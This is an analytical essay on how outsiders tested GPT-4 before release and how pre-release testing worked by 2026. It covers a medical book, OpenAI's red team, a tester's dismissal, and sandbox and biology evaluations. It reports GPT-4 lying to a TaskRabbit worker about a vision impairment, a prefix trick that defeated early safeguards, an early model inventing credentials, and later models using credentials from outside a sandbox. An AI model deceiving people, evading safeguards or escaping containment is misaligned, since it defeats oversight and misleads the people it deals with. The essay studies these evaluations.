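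Horvitz could defend asking contributors for hope by pointing out that others were already looking for problems. Microsoft's own teams were examining safety and fairness, and OpenAI had recruited outside testers specifically to find harms. It is reasonable for different groups to work on different questions. But because Horvitz asked for hope, the anthology's hopeful tone is poor evidence about the balance of benefits and risks. Acemoglu's and Farahany's criticisms are more informative because both had to go beyond the brief to make them.

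Another weakness of Horvitz's questions is that a contributor could evidently answer them passably without testing GPT-4. In a blog post, Tao (2023) describes asking GPT-4 to write its own essay for the anthology from the same instructions, in the role of a research mathematician. The result was on topic and reasonably well written, though "not exceptional in content". If Horvitz had asked each expert for the ten worst mistakes GPT-4 made in their field, the answers would have been more useful to a doctor or a teacher in the spring of 2023, and much harder to write without access to the model.

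### A doctor and a journalist

Lee's project went deeper into a single field. In *First Contact*, the book's opening chapter, he writes that both companies assigned him to find out how the new model might affect healthcare and medical research. He used it daily for more than six months before the release and had thousands of conversations with it. But he was a computer scientist, and by the autumn of 2022 he had realised he didn't know enough medicine to judge what he was seeing.

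Lee telephoned Isaac Kohane, who heads the department of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. Kohane, a specialist in children's hormone disorders, also had a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the 1980s, when famous professors had assured him that their programs were about to change everything. He described the call in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*. Lee said he had needed clearance from the top of the company to speak to Kohane, who must not discuss the matter with anyone else. At a launch event at Harvard's Countway Library in 2023, Kohane recalled wondering what game Lee was playing. He changed his mind after he got access to the model.

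Kohane's best-known test used a case from his own practice, a newborn whose sex was unclear from the genitals. There was an opening at the base of the phallus, and he could not feel any testes. He described this to GPT-4 and asked what it would do next. It proposed scans and hormone tests, and he gave it the result of each step until it reached a molecular diagnosis of 11-hydroxylase deficiency, an inherited lack of an enzyme that the adrenal glands need to make hormones. He said he would be surprised if one in a hundred randomly chosen doctors could have done the same.

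The comparison slightly overstates the model's ability. Most doctors never see such a child, and those who do are specialists like Kohane. He also already knew the answer and supplied each result when the model requested it, which kept the conversation on track. Still, choosing the right next test several times in a row is closer to a doctor's work than answering a multiple-choice exam question. The conversation also let Kohane notice when he disagreed with the model. At one point it disagreed with him because it was considering a rare explanation. He told it that his own was more probable, and it agreed.

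Another test he mentioned at the library is easier to interpret. He described a patient with an unusual form of a genetic disease, listed ten mutated genes and asked which one was responsible. The model chose the gene that laboratory work had already identified. He and his colleagues had not published that result, so the model could not have read it during training. However, a random guess had a one in ten chance of being correct, and this was a single case.

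Kohane told The Cognitive Revolution that he had tried hundreds of scenarios, from first screening to billing codes. He asked friends what they had recently asked their doctors and put those questions to the model. He also tested it on each stage of medical research and found that it did some wonderfully and was clearly not ready for others. This is a sensible way to explore a new tool, and he argued that professionals in every field should do the same, because nobody had a theory that could predict the results. But only a few of the scenarios appear in the book, which gives no count of successes and failures. The lack of such a count is also the main weakness of Microsoft's *Sparks* paper.

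Lee and Kohane both doubted that they could write for the public. At Kohane's suggestion, they recruited Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist who had just left Bloomberg News. She cut whole pages of academic prose and took the patient's point of view. For a while she worked without access to the model, while her co-authors sent her descriptions of what it could do. She recalled at the library that she knew it made things up, but her main feeling was "Just give it to me."

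### The worry about a sales pitch

Lee said at the same event that Microsoft's publicists hated the idea of the book because they thought two elite institutions, Microsoft and Harvard, would make an off-putting pair. Lee also worried that readers would take the book for an advertisement for Microsoft's technology, which was one reason for bringing in a professional journalist. Lee and colleagues state in a note at the front that they often shortened GPT-4's answers but never altered them, and that Microsoft, OpenAI and Harvard Medical School had no editorial control.

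There is no reason to doubt the note, but the two companies could influence the book without editing it. Its first author is a vice-president of one of them and was working on an assignment from both. Altman wrote the foreword, Gates provided an endorsement, and every author had depended on the companies for access. These ties don't make the book false, and Lee's chapter is frank about "alarmingly absurd blunders", but an outsider has to check the strong claims.

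Some of the book's claims are too strong. Lee writes that GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90% of questions from the US medical licensing exam, but he doesn't explain which questions he used. Nori and colleagues had found that the released model scored between 84% and 87%. An earlier version may have scored higher, but readers of the book could not buy it.

The book's prologue is a short story about a hospital doctor who consults GPT-4 on her phone while a patient's blood pressure collapses. The authors introduce it by claiming that everything in it is well within the model's documented abilities. In the story, GPT-4 has the patient's blood counts from the last two days and the results of a recently published drug trial. But the real GPT-4's knowledge stopped in September 2021, according to an answer that Lee prints in the next chapter. It could have done what the story describes only if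 somebody had connected it to the hospital's records and to current journals.

The publisher's review copy also contains a slip. The doctor asks about a patient with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, but the fictional model gives results for melanoma, a skin cancer, and nobody in the story notices.

### A model that stopped arguing

The authors were writing about an unfinished OpenAI product. When they began, the model was still called Davinci3 and was quick to disagree. In the book's opening example, Lee had been struggling to look after his elderly father and wondered whether a machine could keep him company. To try out the idea, he asked the model to play Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's mother. It objected that this would be deceptive and disrespectful. It eventually played along, and very well, but when Lee congratulated it, it replied that Kohane and his mother "deserve better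 than that". Lee wrote that the scolding led him to spend more time with his father.

When he made the same request to the released GPT-4, it agreed politely and added a reminder that it was an AI model. The change had obvious advantages in medicine. Lee and his colleagues had once asked Davinci3 how it knew so much about metformin, a diabetes drug, and it claimed to have a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes. When they challenged this, it said it had been "messing around". The released version answered that it was a language model trained on text.

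All three authors missed the old version a little. Kohane told the audience at Countway Library that it had felt like a real intellectual colleague and now seemed blander, and Goldberg thought OpenAI had more or less lobotomised it. In 2025 Kohane recalled a fierce argument with it over biology, in which he had cited references, and said this had made him trust it more. Their affection may partly reflect selective memory, since the early model also tended to blame users for its own mistakes. A model that argues is useful to a doctor only if it is usually right when it does so.

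Lee said the change was "a big problem" for the book, much of which had been written before the model's character shifted. The authors printed Davinci3's answers in a different typeface, which was honest but left readers with passages about a system they could never use. The model retained its medical knowledge well enough through the further training, as the exam results show, but what the authors had learned about its manner was out of date before the book was published. By 2025 the problem was the reverse of the one in the opening chapter, and Lee told Microsoft Research that the authors had entirely missed the danger of models that flatter and agree too readily.

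### How much time the professions got

Lee wanted the medical community to take charge of deciding whether, when and how to use the technology, but it had little chance to do so before the release. The first detailed account for doctors, *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* by Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023), appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 30 March, sixteen days after the model went on sale. All three authors worked for Microsoft Research or for Nuance, a medical software company that Microsoft owns. The book followed in April. Horvitz had asked his experts for essays, not for advice on whether GPT-4 was ready.

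By then doctors had been using a weaker model for months. Three or four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a colleague who ran a clinic emailed Lee to say that the receptionist was already using it to write notes for patients to take home. Lee and Kohane already knew how readily such models make things up, and the email persuaded them that somebody had to explain this to doctors. Lee's accounts of how their book began differ. In 2023 he said ChatGPT had interrupted a book they had already started, while in 2025 he thought the email had led to the book, though he wasn't sure of the timing. Either way, they could not have published a book about GPT-4 in April 2023 if they had first got access to it in March. This is the best evidence in either project that early access helped a profession.

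The authors could find out little in secret, which limited the help they could give. Lee admitted to Microsoft Research in 2025 that they "just made a bunch of guesses". When the three met again that year to review their guesses, some had held up. They had expected AI to be most useful for paperwork, and software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes had spread very quickly. Their fictional doctor with her phone also had real counterparts. Sara Murray, the chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco, said she gave complicated cases to ChatGPT on her rounds.

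Other predictions were less accurate. Lee had expected far more use of AI to double-check for errors such as wrong doses. Goldberg was frustrated that patients still had no good way to put their whole medical record into a model and ask about it. The authors had not foreseen that models would soon work with images. Goldberg joked that they had "totally punted to the AI" on regulation. In their final review for Microsoft Research, Lee added that they had been fixated on the individual doctor, nurse or patient, and that he had never thought about the care team or the health system as a whole.

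A wider circle of testers would not have prevented all of this. Nobody could have found the flattery problem in a model that scolded its users, and the early version that Microsoft's researchers studied handled only text. But secrecy kept out people who could have helped. A hospital manager or senior nurse would probably have asked about teams and budgets in the first conversation, and a regulator could have contributed on regulation.

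Confidentiality also limited how the insiders could use their expertise. After the release, Kohane and several colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a boy who was short, but not abnormally so, with growth hormone at the low end. When they told the model it was a paediatric endocrinologist and asked whether the boy should have hormone treatment, it argued well that he should. In a separate session they told it that it worked for the insurance company, and it argued that he should not. Kohane thought the insurer's reasoning was better. The treatment costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, so a line of instructions that patients never see could have a large effect on spending and care. Kohane could have run this simple experiment in 2022, but he could not have told other doctors about it.

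Access to the model also didn't include information about how OpenAI had made it. Kohane pointed out in 2023 that he didn't know which medical sources it had learned from. If many of them described practice in South-East Asia, for example, its advice might not suit a patient in Boston.

Even with better information, hospitals probably would not have done much with a few extra months. In 2025 Kohane and Goldberg still complained that individual doctors used AI every day while their institutions set no norms for it. Kohane thought hospitals were at a particular disadvantage because they learned about each new model well after its developers and early enthusiasts did. A hospital needs to run trials, train its staff and agree on who is liable, and giving one Harvard professor confidential access does not start any of that. A stronger version of Lee's plan would have brought in a few hospitals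 as institutions, with permission to test the model on their own records and publish what they found, though many more people could then have leaked the secret.

Early access to GPT-4 could benefit individuals immediately. While the model was still secret, doctors diagnosed a rare tumour in Atul Butte, a former student of Kohane's who had become a professor of paediatrics. Butte's wife, a biologist, sent Kohane the diagnosis and the tumour's mutations. Kohane entered them into GPT-4 and asked about treatment. The model responded with a question about whether the diagnosis was right, since those mutations were not typical of that tumour. By Kohane's account, the doctors had misdiagnosed the tumour, and Butte's diagnosis and treatment changed. Butte died in 2025.

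Kohane told the story to show why every cancer patient should have such help. It is also the clearest example in either project of unequal access, because Butte got a second opinion that almost no other patient could have had. Kohane had promised to tell nobody about the model, and he does not say in his account how he explained where the suggestion came from.

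## OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4

OpenAI recruited outsiders to try to provoke unwanted behaviour from GPT-4 while Eric Horvitz was asking other scholars how the model could help people flourish. It started looking for these testers in August 2022, as the main training run ended, and gave them early versions to attack over the following months. OpenAI described the programme in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card. Nathan Labenz, a tester whom OpenAI dropped after he took his worries to a board member, gave a less flattering account.

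### The testers

OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, education, healthcare, economics and AI alignment. OpenAI chose people with research or work experience in areas where it expected problems. According to Sifted, OpenAI approached Paul Röttger, whose company makes software that detects toxic content, in the autumn of 2022.

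The company acknowledged that this method favoured people with advanced degrees or industry experience, mostly with ties to English-speaking Western countries. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, told her that the model had at one point "acted like a white person talking to me". Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi. She found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, and that even later versions produced stereotypes about marginalised communities. OpenAI concedes in the system card that it designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English. More testers like Gollo and Pakzad would probably have found more faults of this kind.

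The testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If fifty people worked on those terms, they spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, and OpenAI paid them at most about $200,000. Even 2,000 hours is only about one person's working year, which is not much testing for a model that OpenAI expected to change medicine and education.

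The testers mostly used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but given very little safety training, and later versions with safeguards still under development. The base model, which only continues text, was too awkward for most domain experts to use well.

### What they found

Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. But its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and it tended to become vague or wrong when asked for instructions with many steps. OpenAI concluded that the model was most useful to people without scientific training, because it could find and explain public information that was hard to locate.

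Security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at turning them into working attacks. It was better at deception and, when given background on a target, wrote convincing phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or other secrets.

The published accounts of the chemistry tests do not quite agree. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. According to the system card, testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The accounts may differ because they define engineering differently, or because White had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The card also describes a tester who gave GPT-4 similar tools and had it find compounds for sale that were similar to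 a leukaemia drug. White's work is a good argument for using domain experts, because few people at a software company would have thought of the experiment or known how to interpret the answer.

OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months and launching more quietly would each reduce the pressure to rush. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work before the release partly because it feared a race between developers, but it doesn't say whether this forecast changed its plans.

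### How a finding became a refusal

The testers' reports helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build, and OpenAI added some of the testers' prompts to the training data. Most of that data came from people using OpenAI's existing products, so the testers mainly supplied specialised requests that ordinary users seldom make.

The training used a second copy of GPT-4 as a grader. The grader received a request, the model's answer and rules written by people, and it sorted the answer into a category, such as a clear refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe one. The training procedure rewarded clear refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart instead of refusing both.

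In one before-and-after example in the system card, the user asks how to make a dangerous chemical at home from simple ingredients. The early model wrote out the steps, which OpenAI removed from the published text, and the launch version refused. In another, the user asks how to post an antisemitic statement on Twitter without having it taken down. The early model suggested several ways to disguise the message. The launch version did not, but it still wrote a politely worded sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI included this to show that the launch version still had limitations.

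OpenAI says it chose its examples to illustrate particular risks, so they can't show how often the training worked. Its main statistic is that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. This figure compares two different models, and the improvement had several causes, so it doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

### Could GPT-4 look after itself?

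OpenAI gave a separate task to the Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, get money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. A model that could do all this might be very hard to stop.

ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. The researchers then considered whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to remove. They tested parts of the problem separately, with tasks that included installing another language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity, running a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring people online for small jobs.

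In the hiring task, which became famous, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

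The exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie when a task called for one. It gives little evidence of whether the model could survive on its own. OpenAI's short summary also leaves out how much ARC's staff did to set up the exchange. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves.

This result had two serious limits. ARC could not *fine-tune* the model, or give it extra training on a particular kind of task, which might have made it much better at these ones. ARC also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both differences mattered here. It wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published as it released the model, that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement".

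The release turned out not to be dangerous in this respect. In August 2023, ARC's team reported on further tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in *ARC Evals new report*. The team thought casual users who could not fine-tune these models were highly unlikely to come close to getting them to replicate. But it found that better prompts and surrounding software made a large difference, and that developers could accidentally improve the relevant abilities when fine-tuning for other purposes.

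### Labenz's two months

Nathan Labenz joined the programme through his company, Waymark, which used OpenAI's models to write scripts for short video advertisements. Waymark was known for giving useful feedback, so in late August 2022 OpenAI invited it to preview a new model under a code name. Labenz had recently stepped down as chief executive, and he put his other projects aside to test the model full-time for two months, far longer than the typical tester did.

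He told the first part of his story two weeks after the launch, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. To measure the model's expertise, he recreated consultations he had had with doctors, a lawyer and a dentist, because he already knew how those had turned out. The model's advice generally matched the advice he had paid for. He didn't share the rest of the story until November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, then rebroadcast his account on its podcast along with a long interview.

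OpenAI's staff had asked him whether the model might be useful in office work. He was already consulting it instead of a doctor, and he thought they did not realise what they had built. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and they added him to the red team.

The testing effort disappointed Labenz. Few of the testers were active, and at one stage he wrote about half the posts in their shared channel. Some did not know how to get good results from a language model, and one reported no improvement over GPT-3. OpenAI's staff gave little guidance and told testers not to run benchmarks, a rule Labenz got around by typing in questions one at a time.

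The early model was a helpful-only version and did whatever he asked. When he asked how to kill as many people as possible, it suggested ways. When he played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the conversation turned to assassination, and the model named possible targets and gave reasons for each.

OpenAI then supplied a version it called the "Safety" edition and said it expected the model to refuse all unsafe requests. The model refused the blunt question about killing people. But if Labenz started its reply with a few agreeable words, it answered as the earlier version had, and every similar trick he tried worked within minutes. When he reported this to OpenAI, staff could not reproduce the problem and asked whether he was using the right version, so he sent them screenshots.

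Labenz did not think GPT-4 itself could cause a catastrophe, even without safeguards, but he worried about the next model. OpenAI's systems seemed to be growing more powerful much faster than its ability to control them. He asked whether OpenAI had a plan and what conditions the model had to meet before release. The staff said they had a plan but could not tell him anything about it. He told them he felt obliged to speak to someone more senior, and by his account they neither encouraged nor forbade it.

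Labenz first consulted a few well-connected friends in the field, who had heard rumours at most. They advised him to go to OpenAI's board, which controlled the company through a nonprofit and included people who cared about safety, and put him in touch with a member. He expected to compare notes, but the board member had seen a demonstration of the model and never used it. Labenz remembers the member being confident of getting access on request, though he admits that he has gone over the moment so often that the memory may have changed. He urged the member to try the model and to investigate whether the safeguards were keeping up.

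Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team called Labenz. They had heard that he was talking to people, said it was inappropriate, and ended his participation. Another tester had reported him, apparently fearing that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member wrote that Labenz had been "guilty of indiscretions" and that the matter would now be handled internally.

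### OpenAI's side

OpenAI's replies to Labenz are known only from his account. The staff told him that he had seen a very early stage of the work, and later events support that. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and Labenz immediately tried his old prompts on it. People could still get around its safeguards with some ingenuity, but he thought the safeguards were far better than those of the Safety edition. He wrote to OpenAI to say so.

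Other testers had a better impression of the programme as a whole, and many of those Murgia interviewed called the safety assessment rigorous. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses at the Council on Foreign Relations, was surprised by how detailed the model's early help with a cyberattack was, but she and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer. Labenz had left before much of this improvement.

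He also learned that the red team was only part of the work. Microsoft's researchers had been studying the model at the same time, and in July 2023 OpenAI and other developers promised independent testing before release. By the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours, he thought that what had looked possibly negligent in 2022 was "in fact, pretty good", and he could think of little that OpenAI should do differently on safety without changing its overall direction.

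Labenz had one lasting complaint, about a prompt he had submitted during the red teaming. It told the model to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name, a common security question, and even mentioned going to jail. OpenAI says in the system card that it trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests of this kind, but the model complied at launch. Labenz retested the prompt with each update and emailed OpenAI the result. The model kept complying until a new version refused in November 2023, and that version still complied if he worded the request less bluntly.

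### Secrecy and the duty to warn

Some testers were not allowed to say that the programme existed. Rachel Freedman, an AI safety researcher, recalled in an online discussion that OpenAI had not advertised it and that she had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering its existence. OpenAI later released her from the agreement. When another participant asked for a source, she said that because of the secrecy she could offer only her word. She remembered only five to ten researchers, far fewer than OpenAI's figure. Her name is not among the 41 testers thanked in OpenAI's system card, though Labenz's is. She may have belonged to a separate group.

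OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy. A leak would have helped competitors and might have pushed them to hurry, which the tester who reported Labenz also feared. The early model would help with almost anything, so news of it could have attracted people who wanted to steal or misuse it. A developer that cannot rely on outsiders to keep quiet will also probably invite fewer of them.

Labenz's own case is another argument for discretion, because it shows how easily testers who know little can raise a false alarm. If he had gone to a newspaper in October 2022, he would have revealed GPT-4 five months early and given a misleading picture of OpenAI's safety work, since he had seen only a small part of it.

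He went to an OpenAI board member rather than a newspaper, and learned that the board member still had not tried the model two months after a customer had. This was more troubling than the weak safeguards, and later improvements to the model do not explain it. A board in that position depends on what management chooses to tell it. Microsoft's unreviewed trial of an early GPT-4 in India that year suggests that this was not the only gap in oversight.

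Labenz told several outsiders about a secret model, partly because the programme gave him no other way to find out whom to approach. OpenAI could fairly object to this, and the secrecy made his warning look like misconduct. After he reached the board member, his complaint went back to the team it was about, and that team's view of his conduct seems to have settled the matter.

Labenz thinks OpenAI could have avoided much of this by telling its testers more. He wrote to the company that showing people an alarming model and then refusing to explain its plans would radicalise some of them and was an unnecessary risk. OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot and would do some things differently. It could have briefly told testers the conditions for release without revealing anything about how the model worked.

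### What had changed by 2026

The most direct remedy is to give testers a protected way to report to the board. Testers would need a promise that using it doesn't breach their confidentiality agreement, and the person who receives a report should not answer to the team the report is about. The board would also need its own access to the model to judge the reports.

By the end of 2025, two companies had published something partly like this. OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its agreements seemed to require them to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such disclosures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the policy offers few specific guarantees and that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

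Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that allows anonymous reports. The channel seems to be open to outside evaluators as well as staff, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers in AI. That would be a real improvement on 2022. However, reports go to the executive in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive, and they must be about breaches of that policy. Labenz was worried that safeguards were falling behind, which can happen without anyone breaking a written rule. Four of the six major developers that AIWI tracks had published no whistleblowing policy.

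The law gives outside testers limited protection. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, but Transformer notes that it defines "employees" more narrowly than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. A freelance expert who tests a model for 20 hours may well not be covered. A broader federal bill had been introduced in the Senate but looked unlikely to pass soon. In Europe, existing law protects people who report breaches of EU law, and in late 2025 the EU opened a secure tool for reports about AI.

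When OpenAI (2023) set up a permanent network of paid testers after GPT-4, it warned applicants that projects might stay confidential "for an indefinite period". The agreement it has since published limits confidentiality to two years. This is some progress because it lets testers correct the historical record, as Freedman did, but two years is much too long to affect a release.

A right to publish would put more pressure on a developer, since the developer could not bury a bad result. OpenAI's published terms still require its written approval before testers publish, although it has often included their findings in its own system cards. A 2026 open letter on outside evaluators also proposed terms on secrecy and retaliation. Professional evaluators have more bargaining power than individual experts, but they accept strict limits too. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information*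 (2026), the organisation gives each unreleased model an animal code name and restricts knowledge of it to the researchers directly involved. Its staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. Under the policy, even confirming that METR does *not* have access to something is a possible slip, because people can work out the rest by elimination.

These precautions make it easier for a developer to trust METR with a model. But a METR researcher who saw something alarming could not hint at it in public, and would depend on METR's leadership to raise it with the developer. The researcher would still be in a better position than Labenz, because a developer would have to explain why it had stopped working with a well-known organisation, whereas it can remove one tester quietly.

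## How companies test a model before release in 2026

In 2022, OpenAI's outside testers mostly typed questions into GPT-4 and reported what it did. By 2026, large developers relied heavily on automated tests, which produced far more transcripts than their staff could read, and compared the results with danger thresholds they had set beforehand. The testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released with a system card on 9 November 2026, is a good example of how this works and how much still depends on judgement.

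Like its 5.1 predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.2 has a public version, Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these safeguards cover biology and cybersecurity, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, goes through one of Anthropic's chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's tests covered help with biological weapons, automation of AI research, hacking, refusals, safety when the model works as an agent, and alignment. The alignment chapter deals with cheating during training, behaviour on impossible tasks, bias in the model's own favour, and whether the model would publish harmful code where other programmers would download it.

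### Which version the testers had

METR recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It accessed the model through Anthropic's servers and also drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR (2026) notes that a later METR report calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". METR's finding that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results therefore applies to the September version.

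Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a prerelease version with safeguards turned off. Anthropic's staff also test different versions depending on what they want to know. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released seven weeks earlier, Anthropic describes testing the model as a coding agent without the extra protections it adds for customers. The company used a helpful-only variant for the influence-campaign test, as it had with Opus 5.

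In the published results, then, "Mythos 5.2" stands for several systems, and two numbers may not describe the same one.

### Thresholds, and who decides

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger precautions. Before each release, Anthropic judges whether the new model has reached one of these levels.

Crossing a threshold doesn't normally stop a release. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it released the model with expanded biological safeguards. In September, OpenAI likewise strengthened its protections and put GPT-6 Astra on sale, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways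 to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The hardest decision about Mythos 5.2 was whether it had crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Anthropic wants to know when its models start to replace its own scientists and engineers, because progress might then become too fast for anyone to check. One sign it looks for is a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. In September it wrote that its internal measures showed no such doubling for Opus 5.5, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

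Mowshowitz objected strongly to that decision. Only days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was too close to two, and too uncertain, for anyone to say confidently whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic can reply that its test requires the doubling to last, which takes time to establish. METR also thought it unlikely, though it was unsure, that the model could fully automate AI research. Still, it would have been fairer to describe the result as too close to call than to say the threshold had not been crossed.

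Anthropic writes the thresholds and makes these decisions itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revisions to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, which the company applied to Mythos 5.2 three months later. Companies have to be able to revise a threshold that turns out to be badly written, but a revision so soon before a close decision would be easier to trust if someone else had to approve it.

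Mowshowitz says of the process, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low.

### What the biologists found

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns help with making new ones. A company of programmers can't easily tell whether a model has reached CB-2. If the model proposes a change to a virus, someone has to judge whether the change would work, whether it is new, and whether the model explained the difficult part or left it out.

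For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams a hard research problem and 16 hours to write a report with the model's help. Graders then scored the reports. One scenario was about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another was about rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Anthropic presumably chose subjects that aren't weapons so that it could learn whether a model helps with difficult science without asking anyone to design something lethal.

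The extracts from the card that Mowshowitz quotes contain these results:

- 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished in the time without the model.
- Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- No report for any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score.

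The model saved people a lot of time on plans that probably would not have worked. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as original. Terence Tao had the same trouble with GPT-4's mathematics. A tester without a background in biology would probably have given these reports a much higher score.

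The other two results are weaker because both are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and people are not good at estimating how long a job would have taken by another route. The teams also ran into significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools. This was a failure of elicitation, so a determined group with better software and more than 16 hours might get further with the same model.

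*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) used a stronger design. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models, and found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of biology tasks. Because assignment was random, the novices without AI help were a fair comparison for those with it.

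The trial's results are compatible with Anthropic's because the two studies tested different things. The trial had novices do laboratory work, which takes steady hands and practice that a chatbot can't supply, while the team exercise had experts write a plan, which mostly takes reading and calculation. The trial is closer to the concern behind CB-1, that AI might let an amateur make a known weapon, and the team exercise is closer to CB-2. The trial's result was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the models it used were more than a year old when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

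That delay is the main problem with using trials to decide on a release. Researchers tested models from the middle of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks after METR's observations, so results from a trial on that scale would have come after the release decision. It would be worth the money for a developer to run a trial continuously and use it to check whether its quicker exercises predict anything.

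Mowshowitz thinks this small improvement is unlikely to have made the model dangerous, but he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back. The exercise would have a reasonable chance of detecting a jump during training, because feasibility scores would rise from 3 to 7 or 8 before the release. It could not detect a jump that happened because outsiders found a better way to use a model already on sale. He also asks what score would have triggered the threshold. Fixing that score in advance would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result.

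### Three per cent of what?

Anthropic also tests whether a model stays where it is put. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a model can reach. The company deliberately weakened one, gave models work to do inside it, and counted how often they used credentials (such as passwords or access keys) or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates:

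| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% would be convincing even if Anthropic had run only a hundred scenarios for each model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) has a fair headline as a comparison with Mythos 5. But the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is almost meaningless, because Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 independent scenarios per model for a difference that small to be statistically significant by the usual test.

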